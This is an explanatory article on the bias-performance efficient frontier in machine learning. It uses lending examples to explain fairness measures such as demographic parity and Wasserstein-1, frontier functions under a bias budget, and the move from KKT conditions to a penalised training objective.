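# The bias-performance efficient frontier in machine learning: minimising loss under a bias budget, and the penalised form

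## Loss, bias and why they can conflict

The bias-performance efficient frontier is a curve showing the highest accuracy a predictive model can achieve at each level of bias. "Bias" here means a difference between groups of people in a model's outputs or in the decisions that follow from them. In statistics, the word has a different meaning, the systematic error of an estimator. Banks, employers and courts use predictive models to estimate whether someone will repay a loan, do well in a job or reoffend. When developers change a model to narrow a difference between, say, men and women, its predictions often get worse.

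### Scores, loss and cut-offs

Suppose a lender has records of past borrowers. Each record contains some predictors x (income, debts, length of credit history), the outcome Y (1 if the borrower repaid, 0 if not) and a group membership G (0 or 1). The lender wants a function that turns a new applicant's predictors into a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of repayment.

The lender chooses a form of model with adjustable parameters θ and searches over their values, rather than over all possible functions. Logistic regression, a standard choice, multiplies each predictor by a parameter, adds up the results and converts the sum z to a value between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each setting of θ gives one model, f_θ, and all the permitted settings together give the model family. Law can also restrict the family. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from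 using attributes such as race and gender in lending decisions, as Franks and Miroshnikov (2025) explain in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*. A US lender's family therefore contains only models that do not take G as an input.

The lender needs a scoring rule to compare members of the family. Squared error gives each borrower a loss of (Y − f_θ(x))². Cross-entropy gives a loss of −log f_θ(x) for a borrower who repaid and −log(1 − f_θ(x)) for one who did not. The loss L(θ) is the average over all borrowers. A borrower who repaid and had a score of 0.8 has a loss of 0.04 under squared error and 0.22 under cross-entropy; with a score of 0.2, the losses are 0.64 and 1.61. Cross-entropy grows without limit as the score of a borrower who repaid approaches 0, so it penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than squared error does. Under either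 rule, the expected loss is lowest when each score equals the true probability of repayment given the predictors.

To turn scores into decisions, the lender picks a cut-off t and approves the applicants who score above it. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) consider a lender for whom a loan to a defaulter costs 82/18 times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid. That lender breaks even on an applicant with an 82% chance of repaying, so with accurate scores the best cut-off is 0.82. Different costs would give a different cut-off, and the people who build a model often do not know which one the business will use.

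### Measuring bias

The simplest measure is the demographic parity gap, the absolute difference between the two groups' approval rates:

|P(f_θ(x) > t | G = 0) − P(f_θ(x) > t | G = 1)|

If the lender approves 84% of one group and 72% of the other, the gap is 0.12. Hardt and colleagues object to this measure partly because it ignores outcomes. A lender could approve well-qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other and still have no gap, as long as the percentages match. Hardt and colleagues instead propose equal opportunity, which requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups. The equal opportunity gap is the difference in approval rates among people who would repay (Y = 1). Unlike the first gap, it requires reliable records of who repaid.

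Both gaps belong to one particular cut-off. The Wasserstein-1 distance, or W₁, compares the two groups' whole score distributions. It is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the scores of group 0 to turn their distribution into that of group 1. Suppose group 0 has two applicants, with scores 0.4 and 0.8, and group 1 has two, with scores 0.2 and 0.6. The cheapest plan matches them in rank order, 0.4 to 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.6. Each score moves by 0.2, so W₁ = 0.2. Now compute the parity gap at every cut-off:

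| Cut-off between | Group 0 approved | Group 1 approved | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.4 | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |
| 0.8 and 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The five ranges are equally wide, so the average gap is (0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.2, the same number. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, prove that this holds for any scores between 0 and 1. Write F₀(t) and F₁(t) for the share of each group scoring at or below t. The approval rates at cut-off t are 1 − F₀(t) and 1 − F₁(t), so the parity gap there is |F₀(t) − F₁(t)|, the vertical distance between two curves. W₁ averages the horizontal distances between the same curves, since these are the distances between scores of equal rank. Both calculations give the area between the curves, and because the cut-offs span an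 interval of length 1, that area is also the average gap:

W₁ = ∫₀¹ |F₀(t) − F₁(t)| dt

The example also shows why checking one cut-off is not enough, since a lender who checked only t = 0.5 would find no gap. Comparing average scores, a common shortcut, can also fail. Scores of 0.4 and 0.6 in one group and 0.2 and 0.8 in the other have the same average, but W₁ is again 0.2. W₁ is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and then every cut-off gives equal approval rates.

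W₁ gives a cut-off of 0.05, which hardly any lender would choose, the same weight as one of 0.82. It also depends on the scale of the scores, so halving every score halves W₁ even though the ranking of applicants is unchanged. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Model-agnostic bias mitigation methods with regressor distribution control for Wasserstein-based fairness metrics*, count this sensitivity as an advantage. Loss also depends on the scale of the scores, and if the bias measure did not, stretching or compressing the scores could change the loss a great deal without changing the bias.

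### Why reducing bias can raise loss

Measured outcomes often differ between groups. Suppose 90% of group 0 and 70% of group 1 repay their loans. A perfect model would approve exactly the people who repay, so its parity gap, the difference between the groups' approval rates, would be 0.2. A lender who closes that gap must therefore make mistakes, and *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) gives a lower bound on how many. A group's approval rate can differ from its repayment rate only through wrong decisions, so the group's error rate is at least the difference between the two. If the lender approves both groups at the same rate r, the two error rates sum to at least |0.9 − r| + |r − 0.7|, which is at least 0.2 for any r. At least one group then has an error rate of 10% or more. If the lender instead allows a parity gap of d, the lower bound on the sum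 falls to 0.2 − d.

This is only a lower bound. A lender whose current model errs on 15% of one group and 20% of the other is already well above it, so the bound does not show that parity would increase that lender's error. The bound also counts the two groups equally, whatever their size. If group 1 made up a tenth of applicants, the overall error rate could be as low as 2%, with every mistake falling on that group. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) gives a comparable lower bound for models that predict a number and cannot use group membership.

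For the imperfect models that lenders have, reducing bias raises the loss largely because the predictors differ between groups. Let the lender predict the profit on a loan as θx, where x is income measured from the overall average. Suppose the groups are equally large and their income distributions are identical except for their means, which are +m in group 0 and −m in group 1. The two distributions of predictions then differ only by a shift, so W₁ = 2m|θ|. If squared error is lowest at θ*, any other θ raises the loss by (θ − θ*)² times the average of x². Bias reaches zero only at θ = 0, where the model ignores income. With several predictors, the model can remove bias without ignoring them all, because their contributions to the group difference can cancel. *Learning Pareto manifolds in high dimensions* (2025) treats this case for linear regression, with group means μ and −μ. Parity requires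 a coefficient vector perpendicular to μ, so it conflicts with accuracy unless the most accurate coefficients already meet that condition.

Leaving group membership out of the model does not remove the problem, since other predictors can act as proxies for it. Removing the proxies is not enough either. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes credit-scoring research in which deleting a suspect variable and refitting the model did not necessarily restore fairness and could greatly reduce accuracy, partly because correlated variables replaced the deleted one. Leaving out group membership can also make scores less accurate. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology lender, found that the lender's risk estimates were systematically wrong for some groups. Adding race and gender to the model corrected the estimates, but under the corrected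 model approvals would fall by 3 percentage points for Black borrowers and rise by about 1 point for other racial and ethnic groups. US fair-lending law also forbids such a model.

Richer model families can sharpen the conflict between loss and bias. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises a study of US mortgages by Fuster and colleagues (2022), which found that machine-learning credit models were more accurate on average than traditional ones but showed larger racial disparities. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) attributes this result mainly to the models' flexibility, which let them pick up statistical relationships that a simpler model would miss. However, *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* cites a study of a large UK credit dataset in which machine learning improved accuracy without systematically worsening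 fairness. A family that keeps all the old models and adds new ones always offers compromises at least as good as before, even if its most accurate model is more biased.

The severity of the conflict also depends on the bias measure. Suppose the lender approves 90% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in both groups. The equal opportunity gap is zero, but if the groups' repayment rates are 90% and 70%, their approval rates are 84% and 72%. The parity gap of 0.12 is the difference in repayment rates, 0.2, times the difference between the two approval probabilities, 0.6. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove a general version in *The Pokémon Theorem*. They add the parity gap to the larger of two other gaps, the gap in approval rates among repayers and the gap among defaulters. The sum is always at least the difference in repayment rates times the degree to which decisions separate repayers from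 defaulters in either group. So when repayment rates differ, more informative decisions require more bias of one kind or another, and the required bias grows with the difference in rates.

A perfect model has no equal opportunity gap, so better prediction can ease the conflict between loss and bias under that measure. Hardt and colleagues compared the measures on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, dividing people into four racial groups. A single cut-off for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8% for equal opportunity and 69.8% for demographic parity. To meet the last two, the lender could set a separate cut-off for each race. Defaults on any account counted, not only those on the new loan. The ordering of the measures is therefore more informative than the exact profit losses.

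### When the conflict disappears

A badly tuned model is not on the efficient frontier, so better tuning can often reduce both its loss and its bias. Islam and colleagues, cited in *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024), found that sensible tuning could increase fairness without reducing performance.

Loss measures agreement with the outcomes in the lender's file, so if the file is unfair to one group, a model that agrees with it less may be closer to the truth. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) gives conditions under which a fairness constraint makes a model more accurate. In a lending version of one of its examples, the best possible rule would approve half of group 1, and two-thirds of those people would repay, but a random two-thirds of the group's repaid loans are missing from the file. Among the people the best rule would approve, the file then has three defaults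 for every two repayments, and the rule with the fewest errors on the file rejects the whole group.

An equal opportunity constraint prevents that outcome. A lender that rejected every repayer in group 1 would also have to reject every repayer in group 0, which would add too much loss when group 0 is large. The best rule still satisfies the constraint, because random deletions do not change the share of the remaining repayers whom it approves. The deletions do change the group's overall approval rate in the file, which helps explain why demographic parity recovers the best rule under narrower conditions.

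The result depends on strong assumptions: unlimited data, labels that are not too noisy, and groups that truly repay at equal rates. Much of the result depends on the last assumption, because Zhao and Gordon's floor is zero when repayment rates are equal. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) proves more broadly that there are always ideal distributions on which a classifier can be both optimally fair and optimally accurate. But the existence of such distributions gives a lender no reason to think its own applicants come from one.

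Direct evidence is scarce because it needs two sets of labels for the same people. Defrance and colleagues used a dataset of 856 students that had both people's guesses of their school outcomes and the real outcomes. They trained models on the guesses. Fairer models were less accurate when judged against the guesses but more accurate when judged against the real outcomes. The methods whose trade-off looked best against the guesses did worse against the real outcomes. This is one small dataset, and the real outcomes may also be biased. Still, label quality seems to matter a good deal. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which flipping positive labels in the disadvantaged group affected the equal opportunity gap considerably more than reducing the group's share of the training data. A lender with only one set of records can measure how reducing bias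 changes agreement with those records, but the effect on accuracy may differ.

### From portfolios to lending

The idea of listing the best compromises comes from economics. An allocation is Pareto efficient, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In 1952 Harry Markowitz applied similar reasoning to investment. An investor wants a high expected return and a low variance, but usually cannot have the best of both. For each level of variance, some portfolio offers the highest expected return, and these portfolios form the efficient frontier.

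The same construction applies to a family of models, with bias in place of risk and predictive performance in place of return. In *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) computed what they called the "efficient frontier" of the accuracy-fairness trade-off on six datasets by varying the weight on a fairness term. Miroshnikov and colleagues, researchers at the US lender Discover Financial Services, used the name "bias-performance efficient frontier" in 2021 and traced the concept to Pareto and Markowitz. The curve is useful in fair lending, where companies look for less discriminatory alternatives to their models. The mathematics is harder than in the portfolio problem because Markowitz's investor minimises variance, a convex function, over a convex set of portfolios, whereas loss and bias over a family of credit models are in general not convex.

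## Defining the frontier with a bias budget

A lender who wants the most accurate model with a parity gap of at most 0.1 has to solve a constrained minimisation problem. In general, each model f_θ in a family has a loss L(θ) and a non-negative bias B(θ), and the bias budget b is the largest bias a model may have. The problem is to find a model with the lowest loss among those with B(θ) ≤ b. Franks and Miroshnikov define the frontier as the set of solutions for all possible values of b.

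The frontier function V records the lowest loss for each budget:

V(b) = inf { L(θ) : B(θ) ≤ b }

Here inf stands for the infimum, or greatest lower bound, which equals the minimum whenever some model reaches it. Plotting every model in the family as a point, with bias on the horizontal axis and loss on the vertical axis, gives the attainable set. V(b) is the height of the lowest point on or to the left of the vertical line at b.

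V never rises as b grows. If b < b′, every model that meets the budget b also meets b′, so the lowest loss at b′ cannot be higher than the lowest loss at b. This holds for any loss, bias measure or model family. *A Theoretical Approach to Characterize the Accuracy-Fairness Trade-off Pareto Frontier* (2023) describes the same curve in terms of accuracy and fairness, with accuracy never rising as fairness increases from the most accurate classifier to a completely fair one.

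V is also convex if L and B are convex functions of θ and the average of any two permitted parameter settings is also permitted. Let θ₁ be the best setting for budget b₁ and θ₂ the best for b₂. Their average has a bias of at most (b₁ + b₂)/2 and a loss of at most the average of V(b₁) and V(b₂), so V at the midpoint budget is no higher than that average. Convexity means that each further cut in the bias budget raises the minimum loss by at least as much as the previous cut of the same size. *On a fixed-point continuation method for a convex optimization problem* (2022) states that V is non-increasing and convex for constrained convex problems in general, where its graph is called the trade-off curve or Pareto curve. For most credit models, only the first property is certain.

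### A lender with two cut-offs

In an example simple enough to solve by hand, a lender has applicants from two equally large groups and knows each applicant's true probability of repaying, p. This probability is uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 1 in group 0 and between 0 and 0.8 in group 1. The lender approves applicants whose p is above a cut-off, t₀ for group 0 and t₁ for group 1. The loss is the error rate, the share of applicants who either are approved and default or are rejected but would have repaid. The bias is the demographic parity gap.

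Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) study the general version of this problem, finding the lowest error rate subject to a gap of at most δ, in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*. For the parity gap, the best possible form of rule is one cut-off per group, so the lender needs to consider only cut-offs. Separate cut-offs use group membership, which US lenders are not allowed to do. However, Wilms and Heitz (2026) point out in *Fairness vs Performance* that a model without access to group membership can approximate separate cut-offs if its other predictors reveal the group well enough.

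Approving an applicant is an error with probability 1 − p, and rejecting one is an error with probability p. Without a bias budget, the lender should therefore approve whenever p is above 0.5. In group 0 this means approving the 62.5% of applicants with p between 0.5 and 1, with an average error of 0.25, and rejecting the 37.5% with p between 0.2 and 0.5, with an average error of 0.35. The group's error rate is 0.625 × 0.25 + 0.375 × 0.35 = 0.2875. Group 1 is the mirror image, with 37.5% approved and the same error rate. The parity gap is 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25.

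Now move a group's cut-off from 0.5 to t. The decision changes for everyone between the two values, and each changed decision raises the expected error by the difference between p and 1 − p, which is 2|p − 0.5|. Since p has a density of 1/0.8 = 1.25 in each group, the group's error rate rises by

1.25 × ∫ 2|p − 0.5| dp = 1.25(t − 0.5)²

To narrow the gap, the lender raises t₀ to 0.5 + x and lowers t₁ to 0.5 − y. Group 0's approval rate falls by 1.25x and group 1's rises by 1.25y, so the gap becomes 0.25 − 1.25(x + y). The overall error rate is the average over the two groups:

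L = 0.2875 + 0.625(x² + y²)

A gap of b requires x + y = 0.8(0.25 − b). For a given sum, x² + y² is smallest when x and y are equal, so each cut-off should move by 0.4(0.25 − b). Substituting this into L gives the frontier function:

V(b) = 0.2875 + 0.2(0.25 − b)², for b from 0 to 0.25

| Budget b | Cut-off, group 0 | Cut-off, group 1 | Approved, group 0 | Approved, group 1 | Error rate V(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
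| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 28.75% |
| 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 28.80% |
| 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 57.5% | 42.5% | 28.95% |
| 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 29.20% |
| 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 29.55% |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 30.00% |

Full parity raises the error rate from 28.75% to 30%. The first reductions in bias barely raise the error rate, because the first applicants whose decisions change have about an even chance of repaying. Near full parity, the lender rejects people in group 0 with a 59% chance of repaying and approves people in group 1 with a 41% chance. Halving the gap to 0.125 adds 0.31 percentage points to the error rate, a quarter of the increase from removing it. The slope of V is −0.4(0.25 − b), and its size is the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker multiplier on the budget.

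### Slack and infeasible budgets

If the lender sets a budget of 0.4, the best rule is still the one with both cut-offs at 0.5, and its gap is still 0.25. The budget is slack because the lender could lower it to 0.25 without losing any accuracy. In general, V is flat for every budget at or above the bias of the most accurate model. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) defines a frontier over all possible classifiers with limits on several fairness gaps at once, and notes that when every limit is 1 or more, the frontier gives the accuracy of the best unconstrained classifier. This is because a difference between two rates cannot exceed 1, so such limits exclude no classifiers. A budget binds when every lowest-loss model it allows uses all of it, as in the example for every b from 0 to 0.25.

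The frontier depends heavily on the family. Suppose the lender must use the same cut-off t for both groups. For any t between 0.2 and 0.8, the approval rates are (1 − t)/0.8 and (0.8 − t)/0.8, so the gap is 0.25. To get below 0.25, the lender has to approve everyone in group 0 or reject everyone in group 1. The error rate then jumps from 28.75% at b = 0.25 to about 40% just below it, and climbs to 50% as b falls to 0, where the lender approves everybody or nobody. V still never rises with b, but it is neither continuous nor convex.

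Some budgets may be infeasible, meaning that no model in the family meets them, and V(b) is then infinite by convention. A family that includes a constant model, which gives everyone the same score, can meet every budget for the parity gap or W₁, because a constant model has no bias by either measure. Other families can cover a much smaller range of bias. One common approach is to retrain a model under many settings, such as the number or depth of its decision trees, and pick from the results. Miroshnikov and colleagues warn that this may produce a frontier covering only a very narrow range of bias, since each retraining minimises loss without regard to fairness. If a budget falls below that range, the failure to meet it probably reflects the limited search more than the applicants, so a lender should try a richer family before concluding that the budget is out of reach.

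### Ties, dominated models and minima out of reach

Two models can have the same loss but different biases. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) notes that this can happen when cases lie exactly on the optimal cut-off. How the classifier decides these cases doesn't affect its performance but can affect its fairness. If a tenth of group 1 had p exactly equal to 0.5, approving all of them instead of none would leave the error rate unchanged but raise the group's approval rate by 10 percentage points. With a loose bias budget, a lender who only minimises loss might end up with the more biased rule.

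One model dominates another if it is no worse on either bias or loss and better on at least one. Wilms and Heitz define the frontier as the set of rules that no other rule dominates. They trace it for synthetic populations by evaluating millions of combinations of group cut-offs and discarding the dominated ones.

The dominance definition and the budget definition are closely related. If nothing dominates a model with bias β, then no model with bias β or less has a lower loss, so its loss is V(β). Conversely, suppose a model meets a binding budget b with loss V(b). No model with bias b has a lower loss, and every model with less bias has a higher loss, so nothing dominates the original model. The undominated models are therefore those at binding budgets, and on a flat stretch of V only the left-hand end is undominated. When several models tie at a slack budget, the lender should choose the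 least biased.

Models may approach V(b) without reaching it. Suppose every borrower above a certain income repaid and every borrower below it defaulted. Steepening the slope of a logistic regression on income can bring its cross-entropy as close to 0 as we like, but no finite slope makes it exactly 0. As the slope steepens, the scores approach 0 and 1, so W₁ approaches the difference in repayment rates. If that difference is 0.2, then V(b) = 0 for every b above 0.2, but no model attains a loss of 0.

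This is usually harmless, since the lender can come as close to V(b) as it likes. But *A perturbation view of level-set methods for convex optimization* (Estrin and Friedlander, 2020) gives an exception, a problem over matrices in which the objective and the constraint function are both convex. The lowest value of the objective is 0 when the constraint budget is exactly 0, but −1 or lower when the budget is positive, however small. The matrices that achieve −1 have an entry that grows without limit as the budget shrinks. In a lending problem with this structure, exact parity would lead to a much higher loss than near parity. Convexity alone does not rule out such a jump at the smallest feasible budget.

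### The earlier definition through the boundary

In 2021, *Model-agnostic bias mitigation methods with regressor distribution control for Wasserstein-based fairness metrics* defined the frontier without a budget. The definition uses performance, which is minus the loss, and assumes that the parameter set is connected and that bias and performance vary continuously with the parameters. A point is on the frontier if it lies on the boundary of the attainable set, no point with the same performance has a lower bias, and no point with the same bias has a higher performance. The comparisons also include points that models in the family can approach arbitrarily closely but not reach, so the frontier exists even when no model lies on it.

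These conditions do not compare models that differ in both bias and performance, so the definition can admit dominated models. For example, a lender might start with approval rates of 62.5% for group 0 and 37.5% for group 1, and be able only to push them further apart, to 0.625 + s and 0.375 − s, with s between 0 and 0.375. The gap is 0.25 + 2s and the error rate is 0.2875 + 0.8s², so both rise with s. No two rules have the same bias or the same performance, so the conditions eliminate none of them and every rule counts as part of the frontier. This includes the rule that approves everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1, which has a gap of 1 and an error rate of 40%. Under the budget definition, V(b) is infinite for b < 0.25 and equals 0.2875 for b ≥ 0.25, and the only undominated rule is s = 0.

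The assumptions confine the problem to rather special attainable sets. Suppose model A is better than model B on both measures, and the parameters change continuously from A's to B's. When the model first stops being better than B on both measures, it either matches B on one and is still better on the other, which disqualifies B, or it matches B on both. So B still qualifies only if every path from A stays better on both measures until it reaches B's exact bias and performance. This happens when the attainable set is a curve or narrows to a single point somewhere, but not when it has no such bottleneck.

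The difference matters because one-parameter families of adjusted models are common in bias mitigation. It matters even more for a finite list of models, where exact matches in bias or performance would be a coincidence. For finite families, Miroshnikov and colleagues suggest using the frontier of the convex hull or of an α-shape, an outline that can follow the points more closely than the hull does. The budget definition applies unchanged to a finite list and gives a staircase-shaped frontier.

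### Minimising bias under a performance budget

The lender could also turn the problem round, set a limit ℓ on the loss and look for the least biased model that meets it:

W(ℓ) = inf { B(θ) : L(θ) ≤ ℓ }

US discrimination law provides a reason to reverse the problem and minimise bias under a limit on loss. In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) discuss the "business necessity" clause, under which an employer can justify some disparity in outcomes to meet performance requirements, but must show that the disparity is the least possible given those requirements. They train classifiers both ways. In the reversed version, the loss may exceed that of the unconstrained model by at most a proportion γ, and the classifier minimises a simplified measure of bias, the covariance between group membership and an applicant's distance from the decision boundary. Setting γ = 0 selects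 the fairest of the models with the lowest loss, so it changes nothing if only one model has the lowest loss.

In the example with two cut-offs, solving V(b) = ℓ for b gives

W(ℓ) = 0.25 − √(5(ℓ − 0.2875)), for ℓ from 0.2875 to 0.30

A tolerance of 1%, or γ = 0.01, allows an error rate of about 29.04% and lowers the gap from 0.25 to 0.13. A tolerance of about 4.3% is enough for full parity.

Here both problems trace the same curve, and Aravkin, Burke and Friedlander (2012) prove in *Variational properties of value functions* when this happens in general. If lowest-loss models exist at budget b and all of them have a bias of exactly b, then W(V(b)) = b and the two problems have the same solutions. To see why, suppose some model had a loss of at most V(b) and a bias below b. It would meet the bias budget, so its loss could not be lower than V(b). It would therefore be a lowest-loss model with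 a bias below b, which the condition rules out. The proof does not need convexity, so it also covers neural networks and decision trees. Aravkin, Burke and Friedlander include Markowitz's portfolios among their examples, where an investor can minimise risk for a given return or maximise return for a given risk.

The correspondence fails when the budget is slack. In the example, V(0.4) = 0.2875, but W(0.2875) is 0.25 rather than 0.4. In Estrin and Friedlander's minimal case, minimising |x| subject to |x| ≤ 1, the best x is 0 with or without the constraint. Jumps cause a similar mismatch in the other direction. With a common cut-off, a lender who allows an error rate of 35% cannot get the gap below 0.25, which a rule with an error rate of 28.75% already achieves. A flat stretch in W therefore corresponds to a jump in V. The two curves agree at the undominated models.

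Which version to use depends on which limit the lender can state. A regulator or a company policy may specify a maximum gap, while a business may know only how much accuracy it can give up. Aravkin and colleagues show that one can also solve either problem through the other. Since V(b) never rises as b increases, a lender with a loss limit can search over b until V(b) meets that limit.

Fontana, Naretto and Monreale (2025) limit both bias and performance loss in *Optimizing and Tuning Fairness in Machine Learning*. They train neural networks with upper limits on the bias measures and a "performance budget", which lets performance fall at most a fixed amount below the best level recorded so far. They therefore search for a model that satisfies both kinds of limit, rather than minimising bias. Whether such a model exists depends on V. In the example, a gap of at most 0.1 and an error rate of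 at most 29% are incompatible, because V(0.1) is 29.2%.

### Choosing metrics that respond to the same changes

V is well defined for any loss and any bias measure, but some combinations give a curve of little use. Miroshnikov and colleagues call two metrics compatible if rescaling the scores with an increasing function can change both or neither. Such a rescaling preserves the ranking of applicants, so a lender who approves the top half will approve the same people before and after.

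Cross-entropy and W₁ change when the scores are rescaled, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and the AUC depend only on the ranking. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest parity gap at any cut-off. The AUC, a common performance measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen repayer scores higher than a randomly chosen defaulter. If the lender halves every score, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and the AUC stay the same, but W₁ halves and the cross-entropy for a repayer who scored 0.8 rises from 0.22 to 0.92.

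Miroshnikov and colleagues therefore argue against pairing the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance with a loss such as cross-entropy. In the extreme case, where the family contains only rescaled versions of one model, the attainable set is a vertical line and there is no trade-off to study. The objection is less serious for richer families, because minimising the loss at each budget discards the badly scaled versions.

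The opposite mismatch, pairing W₁ with the AUC, does more damage. Multiplying every score by 0.01 cuts W₁ by 99% but leaves the AUC and every decision based on ranking unchanged. With ever smaller multipliers, the lender can bring the measured bias as close to 0 as it likes. The frontier would show bias being removed with no loss of performance, even though nothing would change for applicants.

Franks and Miroshnikov avoid both mismatches by pairing cross-entropy with W₁ and the AUC with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. They also describe a version of W₁ that depends only on the ranking when scores have a continuous distribution. It averages the parity gap over cut-offs drawn from the applicants' scores, so cut-offs near many applicants' scores count for more. The issue does not arise in the example with two cut-offs, because the error rate and the parity gap both depend only on which applicants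 the lender approves.

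## From the budget to a penalty: the KKT conditions

Standard training software minimises a single function of the parameters and has no place for a side condition such as B(θ) ≤ b. Developers therefore usually multiply the bias by a penalty weight ω ≥ 0, add it to the loss and minimise the sum:

L(θ) + ωB(θ)

Franks and Miroshnikov switch from the budget to this sum, which they present as a reformulation by the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) approach. Whatever weight a lender chooses, the model that minimises the sum is the best one for some budget. But unless the loss and the bias are convex, the best model for a given budget may not minimise the sum for any weight.

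The conditions are named after William Karush, who derived them in a 1939 master's thesis at the University of Chicago (Cottle, 2012), and Kuhn and Tucker, who found them independently and published them in *Nonlinear Programming* in 1951.

### The Lagrangian and the four conditions

The Lagrangian combines the loss and the budget in one function:

Λ(θ, μ) = L(θ) + μ(B(θ) − b)

The multiplier μ sets the charge for exceeding the budget. With μ = 0.06, a model whose bias is 0.05 over the budget has 0.003 added to its loss, and a model 0.05 under the budget has 0.003 taken off. A model θ and a multiplier μ satisfy the KKT conditions if all of the following hold, where ∇ denotes the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each parameter:

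| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | ∇L(θ) + μ∇B(θ) = 0 | To first order, no small change in the parameters changes the Lagrangian |
| Feasibility | B(θ) ≤ b | The model meets the budget |
| Non-negative multiplier | μ ≥ 0 | Extra bias never earns a credit |
| Complementary slackness | μ(B(θ) − b) = 0 | Either the model uses the whole budget or the multiplier is zero |

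Stationarity means that any small change in the parameters that raises the bias by a small amount d lowers the loss by μd. The multiplier μ cannot be negative, because some small change would then lower both the loss and the bias, and the model would not be the best one within the budget. Complementary slackness means that μ is zero when the budget doesn't bind, as with a budget of 0.4 in the example with two cut-offs.

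For tighter budgets, the lender moves the cut-offs to 0.5 + x and 0.5 − y, which gives an error rate of 0.2875 + 0.625(x² + y²) and a gap of 0.25 − 1.25(x + y). The slopes of the error rate are 1.25x and 1.25y, and both slopes of the gap are −1.25, so stationarity gives

1.25x − 1.25μ = 0 and 1.25y − 1.25μ = 0

Hence x = y = μ, and the multiplier equals the distance that each cut-off moves. The gap is then 0.25 − 2.5μ. Setting it equal to the budget gives

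μ = 0.4(0.25 − b)

At b = 0.10, μ is 0.06, the cut-offs are 0.56 and 0.44, and the error rate is 29.2%, as the direct calculation found.

Counting applicants gives the same number. Suppose the lender starts at these cut-offs and rejects a further 1% of group 0. These people have about a 56% chance of repaying, so each rejection adds 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12 expected errors. Group 0 is half of all applicants, so the overall error rate rises by 0.01 × 0.12/2 = 0.0006 while the gap falls by 0.01, a ratio of 0.06. Approving a further 1% of group 1 gives the same ratio. If the ratios differed, the lender could reach the same gap with fewer errors by changing more decisions in the group with the lower ratio and fewer in the other.

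To get from the Lagrangian to the penalised sum, multiply out the bracket:

Λ(θ, μ) = L(θ) + μB(θ) − μb

The last term is the same for every model. In the example, it lowers the whole function by 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.006 without changing which θ minimises it. A lender choosing θ can therefore drop it, leaving L + ωB with ω = μ. The budget now affects the result only through the weight. To aim for a gap of 0.05 instead of 0.10, the lender has to know that the right weight is 0.08 instead of 0.06.

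### What a constrained minimum must satisfy

Kuhn and Tucker prove that the KKT conditions are necessary for a constrained optimum if the constraints meet a regularity assumption, called a constraint qualification. With one smooth bias measure and no other limits on the parameters, this assumption holds if ∇B is not zero at the solution.

Kuhn and Tucker show with an example why some such assumption is necessary. They maximise x₁ subject to x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≤ (1 − x₁)³. The region narrows to a sharp tip at (1, 0), where the maximum lies. Both edges are horizontal at the tip, so the gradients of the two constraints that form them are vertical there. The gradient of x₁ is horizontal, so no combination of vertical gradients can cancel it, and no multipliers satisfy the conditions. The same kind of failure occurs when a lender demands exact parity and measures bias by the square of the gap.

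Even when a multiplier exists, the conditions don't show that the model minimises L + μB, because the gradient can be zero at a minimum, a maximum or a point that is neither. In *Intuitions About Lagrangian Optimization*, Kalman and Hoy (2010) call it the "transformation fallacy" to believe that the Lagrangian turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one with the same solution. They trace this belief partly to a remark by Lagrange, who told readers to look for the maximum or minimum as if the variables were independent. They think Lagrange meant only that this procedure yields the right equations. They found the fallacy in several textbooks, including one that Hoy had co-written.

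*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a simple example of this failure. In the notation used here, a single parameter θ runs from 0 to π/2, the loss is cos θ and the bias is sin θ. With a bias budget of 0.6, the best model has a loss of 0.8 and satisfies all four KKT conditions with μ = 0.75. At this model, L + 0.75B is 0.8 + 0.45 = 1.25, which is the highest value for any θ. The sum is 1 at θ = 0 and 0.75 at θ = π/2. A lender who knew the correct multiplier and minimised the penalised sum would therefore choose θ = π/2, which has a bias of 1. No other weight selects the right model either, so the penalised form cannot find this point on the frontier.

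### From a budget to a weight: convexity and Slater's condition

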